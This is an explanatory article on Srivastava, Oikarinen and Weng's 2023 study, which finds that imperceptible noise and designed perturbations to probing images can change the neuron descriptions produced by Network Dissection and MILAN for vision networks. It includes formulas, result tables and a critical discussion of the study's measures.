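# "Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features" (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023): how altered test images change automated neuron descriptions

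## How automated tools describe neurons from a set of images

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), Divyansh Srivastava, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng of the University of California San Diego tested programs that describe in words what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. Such a program runs a set of images through the network and derives a description from each neuron's responses. The researchers found that changes to those images too small for a person to notice can change the description, even though the network itself is unchanged. Weak random noise altered up to 28% of descriptions in the deeper layers, and deliberately designed changes altered more than 80%.

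Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng presented the paper at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2023. According to Oikarinen, then a doctoral student of Weng's, Srivastava led the work. On his website, Oikarinen summarizes it as showing the "brittleness" of methods that interpret a network neuron by neuron. He also develops such methods, and he and Weng published one, CLIP-Dissect, earlier in 2023. In his *Publications* list, he puts the ICCV paper under robustness rather than interpretability, beside *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, which he wrote with Weng and three others in 2021.

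### Neurons and why people describe them

The experiments use convolutional neural networks. Each layer of such a network has many filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes one number at every position, which is large where the input matches the filter's pattern and small elsewhere. These numbers form the filter's activation map for that image. Researchers in this field count a filter and its map (together called a "channel") as one neuron, or unit, because the same weights produce every number in the map. The last convolutional layer of VGG16, one of the two networks in the 2023 study, has 512 neurons.

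Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its overall answers, without assigning each neuron a role, so researchers find out only afterwards what a given neuron responds to. Some neurons turn out to respond to a recognisable kind of object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without any object labels. One of its neurons, unit 150, responded to airplanes. When the researchers switched off the four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

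Reliable descriptions of neurons would let people check a network for things they do not want in it. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* with their description tool, MILAN. They searched for neurons that respond to human faces in networks trained on images with all faces blurred for privacy, and found 142, compared with 213 in the same networks trained on ordinary images. They also trained a classifier on pictures that often had the correct answer written in the corner, then used the descriptions to find neurons that respond to text. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on test images with misleading captions.

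These tools assume that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe, which was disputed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found equally coherent themes in the images that most strongly activate single neurons and in those that most strongly activate random mixtures of neurons. This suggests that individual neurons are no more meaningful than random mixtures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network called AlexNet with random mixtures that carried exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This is fairly good evidence that single neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures do, at least for the concepts they tested.

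### Three steps from images to a description

To find out what a network's neurons respond to, a tool runs a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network. These are often not the images the network was trained on. Srivastava and colleagues observed that the existing tools share the same three-step procedure, although they look different. Below, $f_i(x)$ is the activation map of neuron $i$ on image $x$, and $D$ is the probing dataset.

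The procedure begins by settling what counts as "active" for this neuron. Activations have no natural scale, so the tool sets a threshold from the neuron's own record:

$$T_i = \max\{\,t : P(f_i(x) > t) \ge \eta\,\}$$

Here $P$ is the share of all map positions, over all images in $D$, at which the activation exceeds $t$. Network Dissection, the tool of Bau and colleagues, uses $\eta = 0.005$, so only the top 0.5% of activations pass. For example, a neuron with maps of 14 by 14 values produces about 12.4 million activations over 63,296 images, and about 62,000 of them exceed the threshold. That is about one per image on average, but some images contain a large patch of them and most contain none.

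Next the tool turns each activation map into a mask. The map is much coarser than the image, so the tool enlarges it to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, written $B$, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Then it keeps the pixels at or above the threshold:

$$M_i(x) = [\,B(f_i(x)) \ge T_i\,]$$

The expression in square brackets equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The mask marks the region of the photograph to which the neuron responded strongly.

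Finally the tool compares these masks with every candidate concept $c$ in a set $C$ and picks the best match:

$$c_i^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\{(x, M_i(x)) : x \in D\},\, c\big)$$

The tools differ in the similarity score, $\mathrm{sim}$, and in what $C$ contains. The formula always selects a description, even when the top scores are nearly equal. If "bus" scores slightly higher than "truck", the neuron is listed as "bus", with no indication that "truck" was close.

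### Network Dissection: overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection scores a concept by how well the neuron's mask coincides with the places where the concept really appears. Let $L_c(x)$ be the mask of all pixels in image $x$ that show concept $c$. The score is intersection over union, or IoU, the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas added up over the whole dataset before the division:

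$$\mathrm{IoU}_{i,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why the formula divides by the union. A neuron is tested on six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds only to the three pets. Counting whole pictures instead of pixels, the concept "pet" gets an IoU of 1. "Dog" gets 0.67 because it misses the cat, and "animal" gets 0.5 because the neuron responds to only half the animals. A score that measured only how many of the active pictures fit the description would give "animal" a perfect score, the same as "pet".

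To provide the masks $L_c$, Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden dataset (short for "broadly and densely labeled") from five existing collections. Its concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
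| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated from the pixels |

People had outlined the regions for objects, parts and materials by hand. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Not every image has labels from every category, so the sums in the IoU include only images with at least one label from the concept's category.

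The IoU scores are usually low. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept once its IoU passed 0.04. The airplane neuron of the 2020 study scored only 0.09, and unit 191 in the last convolutional layer of the same VGG16 network, described as "bus", scored 0.15. The airplane neuron could still separate airplane pictures from other pictures with 85.6% accuracy in a test that weighted the two groups equally. A description with a low IoU can therefore still be correct, but the winning concept often accounts for only a modest part of what the neuron responds to.

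These descriptions are imperfect even when nobody interferes. Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge them for AlexNet neurons that people had already found interpretable. The workers accepted 71% of the tool's descriptions in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of descriptions written by humans. Part of the shortfall arises because the tool can only choose among concepts in Broden. Its makers wrote that it "works only as well as the underlying data set".

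In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn masks with masks for 1,825 concepts drawn by a segmentation model, a second neural network that outlines objects in pictures. The method therefore no longer needed Broden and could use any set of pictures as the probing dataset. They also moved the threshold to the top 1%.

### MILAN: a phrase for the most activating images

MILAN does away with the list of concepts and writes a phrase. For each neuron it takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most, with masks marking the active regions (its threshold is the top 1% of activations). Hernandez and colleagues call this the exemplar set, $E_i$. The best description $d$ is the one with the highest pointwise mutual information with that set:

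$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E_i) = \log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d)$$

The first term is the log probability that a person shown these image regions would describe them with $d$. The second is the log probability that a person would use $d$ for a neuron picked at random, and subtracting it penalises phrases that fit everything. In an invented example, 10% of people would describe a set of regions as "animals", a phrase they use for 5% of all neurons, and 5% would write "grass near animals", a phrase they use for one neuron in 2,000. For these regions, "animals" is twice as likely as usual and "grass near animals" is 100 times as likely, so the more specific phrase scores higher.

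Neural networks estimate both probabilities. To train them, Hernandez and colleagues collected exemplar sets for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models and had three people describe each set. An image-captioning model learned $p(d \mid E_i)$ from these descriptions, and a small language model learned $p(d)$. The raw formula produced clumsy English because it also penalizes words like "the", so the researchers kept only a fifth of the penalty and applied it to 50 candidate phrases to which the captioning model gave high probability.

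MILAN's phrases agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's one-word labels did, though neither method matched the human descriptions closely. For neurons in AlexNet trained on ordinary object photographs, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical phrases score 1. Hernandez and colleagues warned that MILAN's descriptions are "partial" and potentially "noisy", because they are based on a neuron's behaviour over a small, fixed number of images.

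Both tools are now old, and *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists many successors. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to words using a model trained on images with captions. Describe-and-Dissect gives ready-made language models the images that most activate a neuron. MAIA, an agent, can also edit images and test how the neuron responds. Most of these tools still start by recording how neurons respond to a chosen set of images.

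### Where the probing images enter

In the three steps, only the function $f_i$ comes from the network under study. Everything else depends on the probing images. The threshold $T_i$ is a percentile of the activations they produce, and each mask $M_i(x)$ is an image's activation map cut off at that threshold. The similarity score uses no information about the neuron except these masks. MILAN also selects its 15 exemplars from the probing images, and the 2020 version of Network Dissection also computes the concept masks from their pixels.

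Someone who can alter the images can therefore change the description without access to the network's weights at the time of the analysis. They do not have to alter every image. The same threshold applies to the whole dataset, so if a few thousand altered images produce unusually high activations, the threshold rises and the masks shrink on all the other images too.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone would want to alter the test images. An auditor wants to know whether a vision model has neurons that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor cannot collect suitable images for every task, so the developer supplies them and the auditor checks them for tampering. A developer with a biased model then has a reason to supply altered images that look normal but yield harmless descriptions. The case assumes a fairly trusting auditor, but poor transmission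 or careless processing could also accidentally add noise to the images. Two years later, in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) still called the influence of probing datasets "often overlooked".

### Earlier attacks on predictions and heat maps

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely visible change, computed to mislead a neural network, can make it misclassify an image it had recognised correctly. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. Such an attack succeeds when the network's answer changes. The attacks in the 2023 study instead aim to change what an analyst concludes about a part inside the network, whether or not the network's answer changes.

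*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) is closer to *Corrupting Neuron Explanations*. It attacks heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced the network's decision on one image. The altered images looked the same as the originals and received the same label, but the heat map moved to a different part of the picture. Each attack affects the explanation of only one image, whereas a neuron's description is a claim about the network in general, drawn from thousands of images, and people will apply it to images that nobody has altered.

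Srivastava and colleagues call their study the first robustness analysis of neuron explanation methods. That holds if the term means tools that assign descriptions to neurons, but Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, had already attacked two related methods in a similar way. One of these, TCAV, measures how much a concept such as "striped", which the user defines with example pictures, matters to a network's decisions. The other generates synthetic images of what activates a neuron, steered towards such a concept. By slightly altering the example pictures, Brown and Kvinge could make stripes appear irrelevant to recognising zebras, or corgis appear important for recognising honeycombs. They described the small number of examples as a single point of failure. In their TCAV tests on stripes, each set defining the concept had 40 pictures. Network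 Dissection uses the 63,296 images of Broden, so it was much less obvious that anyone could shift its results by changing a small share of them.

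## What random noise does to the descriptions

Srivastava and colleagues began with random noise, which can be produced without knowing anything about the network. They ran Network Dissection and MILAN on a VGG16 network trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, first with clean images and then with noise added to them. Network Dissection used the Broden images, and MILAN used the 36,500 Places365 validation images, which were held back from training.

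The main experiment used Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, sets the typical size of the change. Roughly two thirds of the pixel values move by less than $\sigma$, and about one in 20 moves by more than twice $\sigma$. The researchers tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 0.02 is about five steps and 0.05 is about 13.

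The researchers judged the images "visually unchanged" even at a noise level of 0.05. Other robustness research uses much stronger noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged photographs for testing image classifiers. Its five levels of Gaussian noise run from 0.08 to 0.38, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020), so even the mildest is stronger than any used in the 2023 noise experiment.

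### When a description counts as changed

For Network Dissection, any new label counts as a change. MILAN generates free-form phrases, and two phrases can mean the same thing in different words, so the researchers measured similarity with the F1-BERT score from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019).

The score relies on BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Words with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the vectors for one phrase and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ those for the other, all scaled to length 1. The product $x_i^\top y_j$ then equals 1 if two vectors point the same way and is lower otherwise. The score is

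$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i^\top y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i x_i^\top y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the numbers of words. $R$ pairs every word of the first phrase with the most similar word of the second and averages the similarities. $P$ does the same in the other direction, and $F$ combines the two. "Vehicle windows" and "car windows", for example, score 0.942.

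To set a cutoff score for counting a description as changed, the researchers randomly drew 500 pairs of clean and altered descriptions and judged by hand whether the two phrases in each pair meant the same thing. They chose 0.642, where the number of harmless rewordings counted as changes equaled the number of real changes missed. Any pair scoring at or below this cutoff counts as changed.

### Results in the last convolutional layer

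The fullest results are for conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG16. With noise in every image, these percentages of its 512 descriptions changed:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The "up to 28%" in the paper's abstract is MILAN's result at a noise level of 0.02. At the same level, Network Dissection changed 31 of 512 labels, about a fifth of MILAN's rate.

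A second table reports the Network Dissection test again with slightly different counts, for example 30 neurons instead of 31 at 0.02 and 91 instead of 90 at 0.05. If these are separate runs with fresh noise, the overall rate depends very little on the particular noise drawn.

The gap between the tools has several possible causes. MILAN bases each phrase on only 15 images, so replacing a few of them can change the phrase, whereas Network Dissection adds up overlaps across the whole dataset. MILAN's captioning model also takes the noisy images as input, while Network Dissection compares the neuron's masks with outlines that people drew on the clean images, which noise does not alter. The tools also ran on different sets of images and had different rules for what counts as a change. The experiment does not separate these causes, so the table does not show that MILAN is five times as fragile.

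The researchers also added noise to only part of the dataset:

| Share of images with noise | Network Dissection, 0.02 | Network Dissection, 0.05 | MILAN, 0.02 | MILAN, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| 60% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| 100% | 6.1% | 17.6% | 28.7% | 41.8% |

The effect on Network Dissection grows roughly in proportion to the share of noisy images. For MILAN, noise in a fifth of the images produces almost 40% of the full effect, probably because MILAN uses small exemplar sets. If a random fifth of the images are noisy, the chance that a neuron's 15 exemplars include none of them is $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%, so nearly every description is based on at least one noisy image.

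### Earlier layers and other kinds of noise

Noise changes fewer of Network Dissection's labels in earlier layers. With noise of 0.05 in every image, 6.1% of labels changed in conv4_3, the last layer in the fourth of VGG16's five blocks. In conv3_3, one block earlier, two of 256 labels changed, and the researchers saw no changes in the layers they tested in the first two blocks.

MILAN's phrases changed in every layer. At the same noise level, the average F1-BERT score between clean and noisy descriptions was 0.84 in conv1_2, near the start of the network, 0.81 in conv3_3, and 0.74 in both conv4_3 and conv5_3. Scores also varied widely between neurons. In conv5_3 the standard deviation was 0.28, so some phrases barely changed while others scored far below the cutoff. The paper does not explain why deeper layers are more sensitive. One plausible reason is that each layer works on the output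 of the layer before it, so small disturbances can build up.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried uniform noise, in which every change within a fixed range is equally likely, and Bernoulli noise, which has only two possible values, such as plus and minus 0.05. Uniform noise of 0.05 changed 21.7% of Network Dissection's labels in conv5_3, a little more than Gaussian noise did, but at 0.02 it changed only 1.2%. Bernoulli noise changed many more labels, 12.5% at 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05, so the researchers later compared their designed perturbations against it.

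The Bernoulli figures are surprising because the choice between Gaussian and Bernoulli noise of equal standard deviation should make little difference after VGG16's first layer. Each filter in that layer computes a weighted sum of 27 values, from a patch of three by three pixels in three colours, and sums of that many independent random values have nearly the same distribution for both kinds of noise. MILAN's results fit this expectation, with average scores in conv5_3 of 0.742 for Gaussian and 0.730 for Bernoulli noise. The paper gives no formula for its Bernoulli noise, and the two kinds may not have been equally strong in the Network Dissection runs, so the 41.6% is weaker evidence than the Gaussian results.

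### How many of the counted changes matter

The paper lists sample pairs of MILAN descriptions with their scores. The pairs come from the experiments with designed perturbations, but the same score and cutoff apply to the noise results.

| Clean description | Altered description | Score | Counts as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| doors | wall | 0.858 | No |
| the top of round objects | circular shaped objects | 0.659 | No |
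| containers | circular object | 0.638 | Yes |
| doors | buildings | 0.604 | Yes |
| blue areas in pictures | blue skies | 0.552 | Yes |
| trees and flowers | green colored objects | 0.422 | Yes |
| vertical lines | fencing | 0.327 | Yes |

The score misses some real changes in meaning and counts some trivial ones. "Doors" and "wall" are different things, yet the pair scores well above the cutoff. "Blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" could easily describe the same photographs, as could "vertical lines" and "fencing", the pair with the lowest score in the list. Other counted changes, such as "containers" to "circular object", would mislead someone who relied on the new phrase.

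Short phrases are hard to compare with this kind of measure. Zhang and colleagues tested their score on translations and image captions, but MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, according to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found that BERT is worse at recognising phrases with the same meaning when they are short. For single words that people had rated as the strongest synonyms, the average similarity was 0.76, but "fervor" and "enthusiasm" reached only 0.52.

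Srivastava and colleagues also do not state which BERT model they used or whether they rescaled the scores. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version in which unrelated sentences score about 0. Without knowing the model and the version, nobody can confidently apply the 0.642 cutoff to other descriptions.

Because the cutoff balances the two kinds of error, it should count about the right number of changes in the 500 pairs used to set it, but not necessarily in the noise runs. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of the 500 pairs really differed in meaning and that the cutoff misjudged 30 pairs in each direction. It would then miss 10% of real changes and wrongly flag 15% of the other pairs. If noise really changed the meaning of 20% of descriptions, the same error rates would give a count of 30%. The inflation would be smaller if many descriptions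 stayed word for word the same, since identical phrases always score 1. The paper does not report how many pairs the cutoff misjudged or which experiments the pairs came from, so the size of this error is unknown.

Several quite different phrases can suit one neuron, so a real difference between two descriptions does not always mean that one is wrong. When three people described the same images for each neuron for MILAN, their average agreement on a BERT-based score was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. For one AlexNet neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". If "Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features" and the MILAN paper computed the score in the same way, most pairs of human descriptions would count as changed, even though the images were identical. People vary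 their wording more than a single program does, so this is not a fair estimate of how often MILAN's changes are harmless.

Network Dissection's labels avoid the problem of wording but are sensitive to near ties. When "bus" only just beats "truck", a tiny shift in the masks can swap them, and the swap counts as much as a change from "bus" to "sky". The paper does not report the gap between the best and second-best concepts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 31 changes at 0.02 were near ties. The count also appears to include every neuron in the layer, because the published percentages are multiples of 1/512. Some of these neurons may fall below the 0.04 IoU that Bau and colleagues required of a detector, and a new label for such a neuron matters little because the old one was also unreliable.

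The paper does not report a baseline for either tool, meaning how many descriptions change when someone reruns it without any noise. For Network Dissection the number must be very small, since noise of 0.01 changed no more than four labels out of 512. For MILAN, the lowest published rate of changed descriptions is 6.5%, with noise of 0.01 in a fifth of the images. MILAN's search for a phrase involves no random choice, so its baseline should be close to zero, but a rerun on clean images would have shown whether it is.

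The paper also does not compare the effect of noise with the effect of using a different sample of clean images, which would be a more useful comparison. When Yan and colleagues later resampled clean images for ResNet-50, a neuron's most common Network Dissection label appeared in only 79.2% of runs on average. Weak noise may therefore change Network Dissection's labels less than the choice of clean images does, although the two experiments used different networks.

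### What follows for accidental damage

The experiment is a better model of noise from a dim room or a poor camera sensor than from a bad connection, although Srivastava and colleagues call the result significant partly because noise "could happen naturally through noisy transmission". Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that Gaussian noise, the kind tested here, can appear in photographs taken in low light, whereas bit errors can cause impulse noise, in which scattered pixels take on wildly wrong values. Computers also usually check transmitted files for errors. Srivastava and colleagues did not test impulse noise, blur or heavy image compression, and they ran the noise experiments on only one network.

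Within those limits, the results show that noise too weak to see can change these tools' descriptions of neurons in deep layers. The risk depends heavily on the tool and on how much of the dataset is noisy. If a fifth of the images had noise of 0.02, perhaps because one batch came from a worse camera, the results for conv5_3 suggest that about seven of Network Dissection's 512 labels would change. They also suggest that about 58 of MILAN's phrases would count as changed, some of them only in wording.

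## Perturbations designed to change a description

Random noise changes descriptions haphazardly, so it is of little use for disguising a particular neuron. Srivastava and colleagues therefore computed changes to the probing images that push one chosen neuron's description away from the original. In their audit scenario, the developer of a biased model would make these changes too small for the auditor to notice by eye.

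### What the attacker needs

The developer needs the network's gradients, which show how a slight change in each pixel affects a neuron's activation. They also need to control some of the images and know which pixels show the old concept and which show the new one. The developer doesn't change the network or the hand-drawn outlines of the concepts. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, by contrast, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained the network to mislead the analyst.

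Srivastava and colleagues also raise the possibility that an outsider could tamper with the images in transit. Unlike the model's developers, an outsider might not have its gradients, but can sometimes use those of another neural network instead. Brown and Kvinge used one network to compute altered pictures of stripes, and the same pictures also misled TCAV about two networks with different designs. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether their own perturbations transfer to other networks.

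Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) describe a similar audit in more detail in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. A company's model treats two groups differently, and an auditor wants to know whether it relies directly on a sensitive feature such as gender. The auditor uses SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's output. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of its records. By carefully choosing which genuine records to send, the company could reduce the sensitive feature's apparent contribution by up to 90% without changing the model, while keeping the selection hard to detect with statistical tests.

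The scenario fits the original Network Dissection poorly, because that method uses Broden, a public dataset, and an auditor could download a clean copy. It fits MILAN and the 2020 version of Network Dissection better, since neither needs Broden.

### Replacing the description with something gradients can change

Ideally, the attacker would find the smallest change to the images that alters the description. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to image $x_j$, and let $\|\delta_j\|_\infty$ be the largest change to any single pixel value in it. The problem is then

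$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_j \|\delta_j\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i^*(\{x_j + \delta_j\}) \neq c_i^*(\{x_j\})$$

where $c_i^*$ is the description of neuron $i$, as before.

This is hard to solve because descriptions change abruptly. The tool applies a threshold to the activations and then picks the concept with the highest score. As the pixels change, the label stays "bus" until another concept scores higher. Until then, the gradient of the label is zero, so it can't be used to decide how to change the pixels.

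Srivastava and colleagues replaced the label with a quantity that does vary smoothly, the neuron's average activation over the pixels that show a concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{act}^{avg}_{i,c}(x) = \frac{\sum_k B(f_i(x))_k\, L_c(x)_k}{\sum_k L_c(x)_k}$$

Here $k$ runs over the pixels, $B(f_i(x))$ is the activation map enlarged to the size of the image, and $L_c(x)$ is the mask of pixels that show the concept. For each image, the attack lowers this average for the old concept $c_i^*$ and raises it for a new concept $t$:

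$$\min_{\delta_j}\ \mathrm{act}^{avg}_{i,c_i^*}(x_j+\delta_j) - \mathrm{act}^{avg}_{i,t}(x_j+\delta_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the most that any pixel value may change, so 2/255 allows two brightness steps. The altered values must stay between 0 and 1 so that the image remains valid. If an image shows a bus but no bed, the average for "bed" is undefined. The attack presumably drops the missing term, though the paper does not explain how such images are handled.

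To solve this problem, the researchers used projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking neural networks. Writing $J$ for the difference to be minimised, each step computes

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x^k))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower $J$. The program moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $J$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit, and the process repeats. According to *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), researchers regard this as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

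The objective includes neither the activation threshold nor the tool's similarity score, so the attacker can perturb each image separately without knowing how the tool scores concepts. However, optimizing the objective does not guarantee a new description, so the attacker has to rerun the tool to check whether the attack worked.

### Why a modest shift is enough

An invented example shows how the smooth objective affects the label. Suppose a neuron has 100 active pixels in the dataset, and buses and beds each cover 300 pixels without overlapping. At first, 50 of the active pixels lie on buses, 20 on beds and 30 elsewhere. The IoU is $50/(100+300-50) = 0.143$ for "bus" and $20/(100+300-20) = 0.053$ for "bed", so the neuron gets the label "bus".

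The attack weakens the neuron's response to buses and strengthens its response to beds. The number of active pixels stays at 100 because the same share of activations always exceeds the threshold, but 22 of them now lie on buses and 48 on beds. The IoU of "bus" falls to $22/378 = 0.058$, that of "bed" rises to $48/352 = 0.136$, and the label becomes "bed". Only 28 active pixels had to move, and the neuron still responds to some buses.

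### Turning a bus neuron into a bed neuron

The paper's main example is unit 191 in conv5_3 of VGG16, which Network Dissection described as "bus" on clean images, with an IoU of 0.15. The researchers altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, or 4%. With changes of up to 2/255, the IoU of "bus" fell to 0.10. At 3/255, the label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

The false label scored higher than the original, and both were well above the 0.04 threshold for a detector. An auditor who treated the IoU as a measure of confidence would have trusted "bed" slightly more than "bus".

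The researchers changed MILAN's description of the same neuron from "buses" to "beds", also at 3/255, by altering 800 of the 36,500 validation images (2.2%). They also changed Network Dissection's label for unit 191 to "food", using changes of up to 5/255, and its label for unit 482 from "pot" to "stove" at 3/255. These are selected successes, so they show that such changes are possible but not how often they work.

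### Success rates for Network Dissection

For a larger test, the researchers attacked neurons in several layers of VGG16 and of ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ordinary object photographs. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes a neuron's label at all, while a targeted attack has to change it to a chosen concept. Altering less than 10% of Broden's images was enough for each attack, because most concepts appear in less than 5% of them and only images that show the old or new concept have to be altered.

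The table gives the percentage of attacked neurons for which Network Dissection's label changed as required.

| Network and layer | Untargeted, 2/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 6/255 | Targeted, 2/255 | Targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 conv1_2 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 54.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| VGG16 conv2_2 | 4.1 | 22.5 | 38.8 | – | – | – |
| VGG16 conv3_3 | 34.9 | 58.1 | 67.4 | 4.7 | 14.0 | 25.6 |
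| VGG16 conv4_3 | 57.5 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 46.8 |
| VGG16 conv5_3 | 70.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 7.8 | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 layer1 | 16.3 | 76.3 | 87.5 | 9.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 layer2 | 29.2 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-50 layer3 | 75.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-50 layer4 | 79.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 2.7 | 23.0 | 32.4 |

The "more than 80%" in the abstract therefore refers to untargeted changes in the deeper layers at 4/255 or above. The weakest untargeted results, for conv2_2, appear only in the appendix.

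Changing a neuron's label to a chosen one is much harder than just changing it. At a perturbation size of 2/255, fewer than one in ten targeted attacks succeeded in any layer, although the untargeted attack changed most labels in the deepest layers. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that breaks down a language model's activations into interpretable features. Replacing a single token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt changed most of the strongest features, and it was easier to disrupt the overall set of features than to make it match the set for an unrelated text.

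The biased developer in the audit scenario needs a harmless description, but not any particular one. An untargeted attack might only change the label to a closely related one, such as "bus" to "truck", which could still alert the auditor. The untargeted rates therefore probably overstate how often the developer would succeed, and the targeted rates probably understate it.

Pushing the neuron towards a particular concept changed more labels, even when any new label counted as a success. The researchers compared their usual objective, with a new concept picked at random, against a version that only lowered the activation on the old concept. At a strength of 4/255, the full objective changed 96.1% of labels in conv5_3, while the simpler version changed 53.9%. In conv1_2, the simpler version changed no labels at any strength.

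Neurons described as objects, parts, scenes or materials were the easiest to attack, with success rates of 100% in the untargeted test on VGG16. Colours and textures were more resistant. Colours may be harder to attack partly because of the limit on altered images. The average colour appears in more than 90% of Broden's images, so altering less than 10% of the dataset can affect only about a tenth of the images that contain it. Textures are much rarer, so the limit cannot explain their resistance. Colour and texture labels are common in early layers, where the attack was generally weaker, so the type of concept may matter less than the layer.

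### Success rates for MILAN

MILAN has no outlines showing where each concept appears in an image, so the researchers derived them from a run on unaltered images. If MILAN describes a neuron as "buses", the attack treats the regions where that neuron is active as the places that show buses. An attacker can therefore target only descriptions that MILAN already gives to some neuron in the network.

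Untargeted attacks altered only 800 images and changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 (about 0.008). Clean and altered descriptions then had an average F1-BERT score of 0.54 in conv5_3 of VGG16 and 0.41 in layer4 of ResNet-50, both below the cutoff of 0.642. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, added to every image, changed descriptions less, with a score of 0.74 in conv5_3. The attacks had little effect in the first two blocks of VGG16, where average scores were 0.84 to 0.94.

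Some of the new phrases were plainly wrong. "Birds" became "human faces", and "a table" became "body parts". In another example, "plants" became "green grass", which might describe the same pictures.

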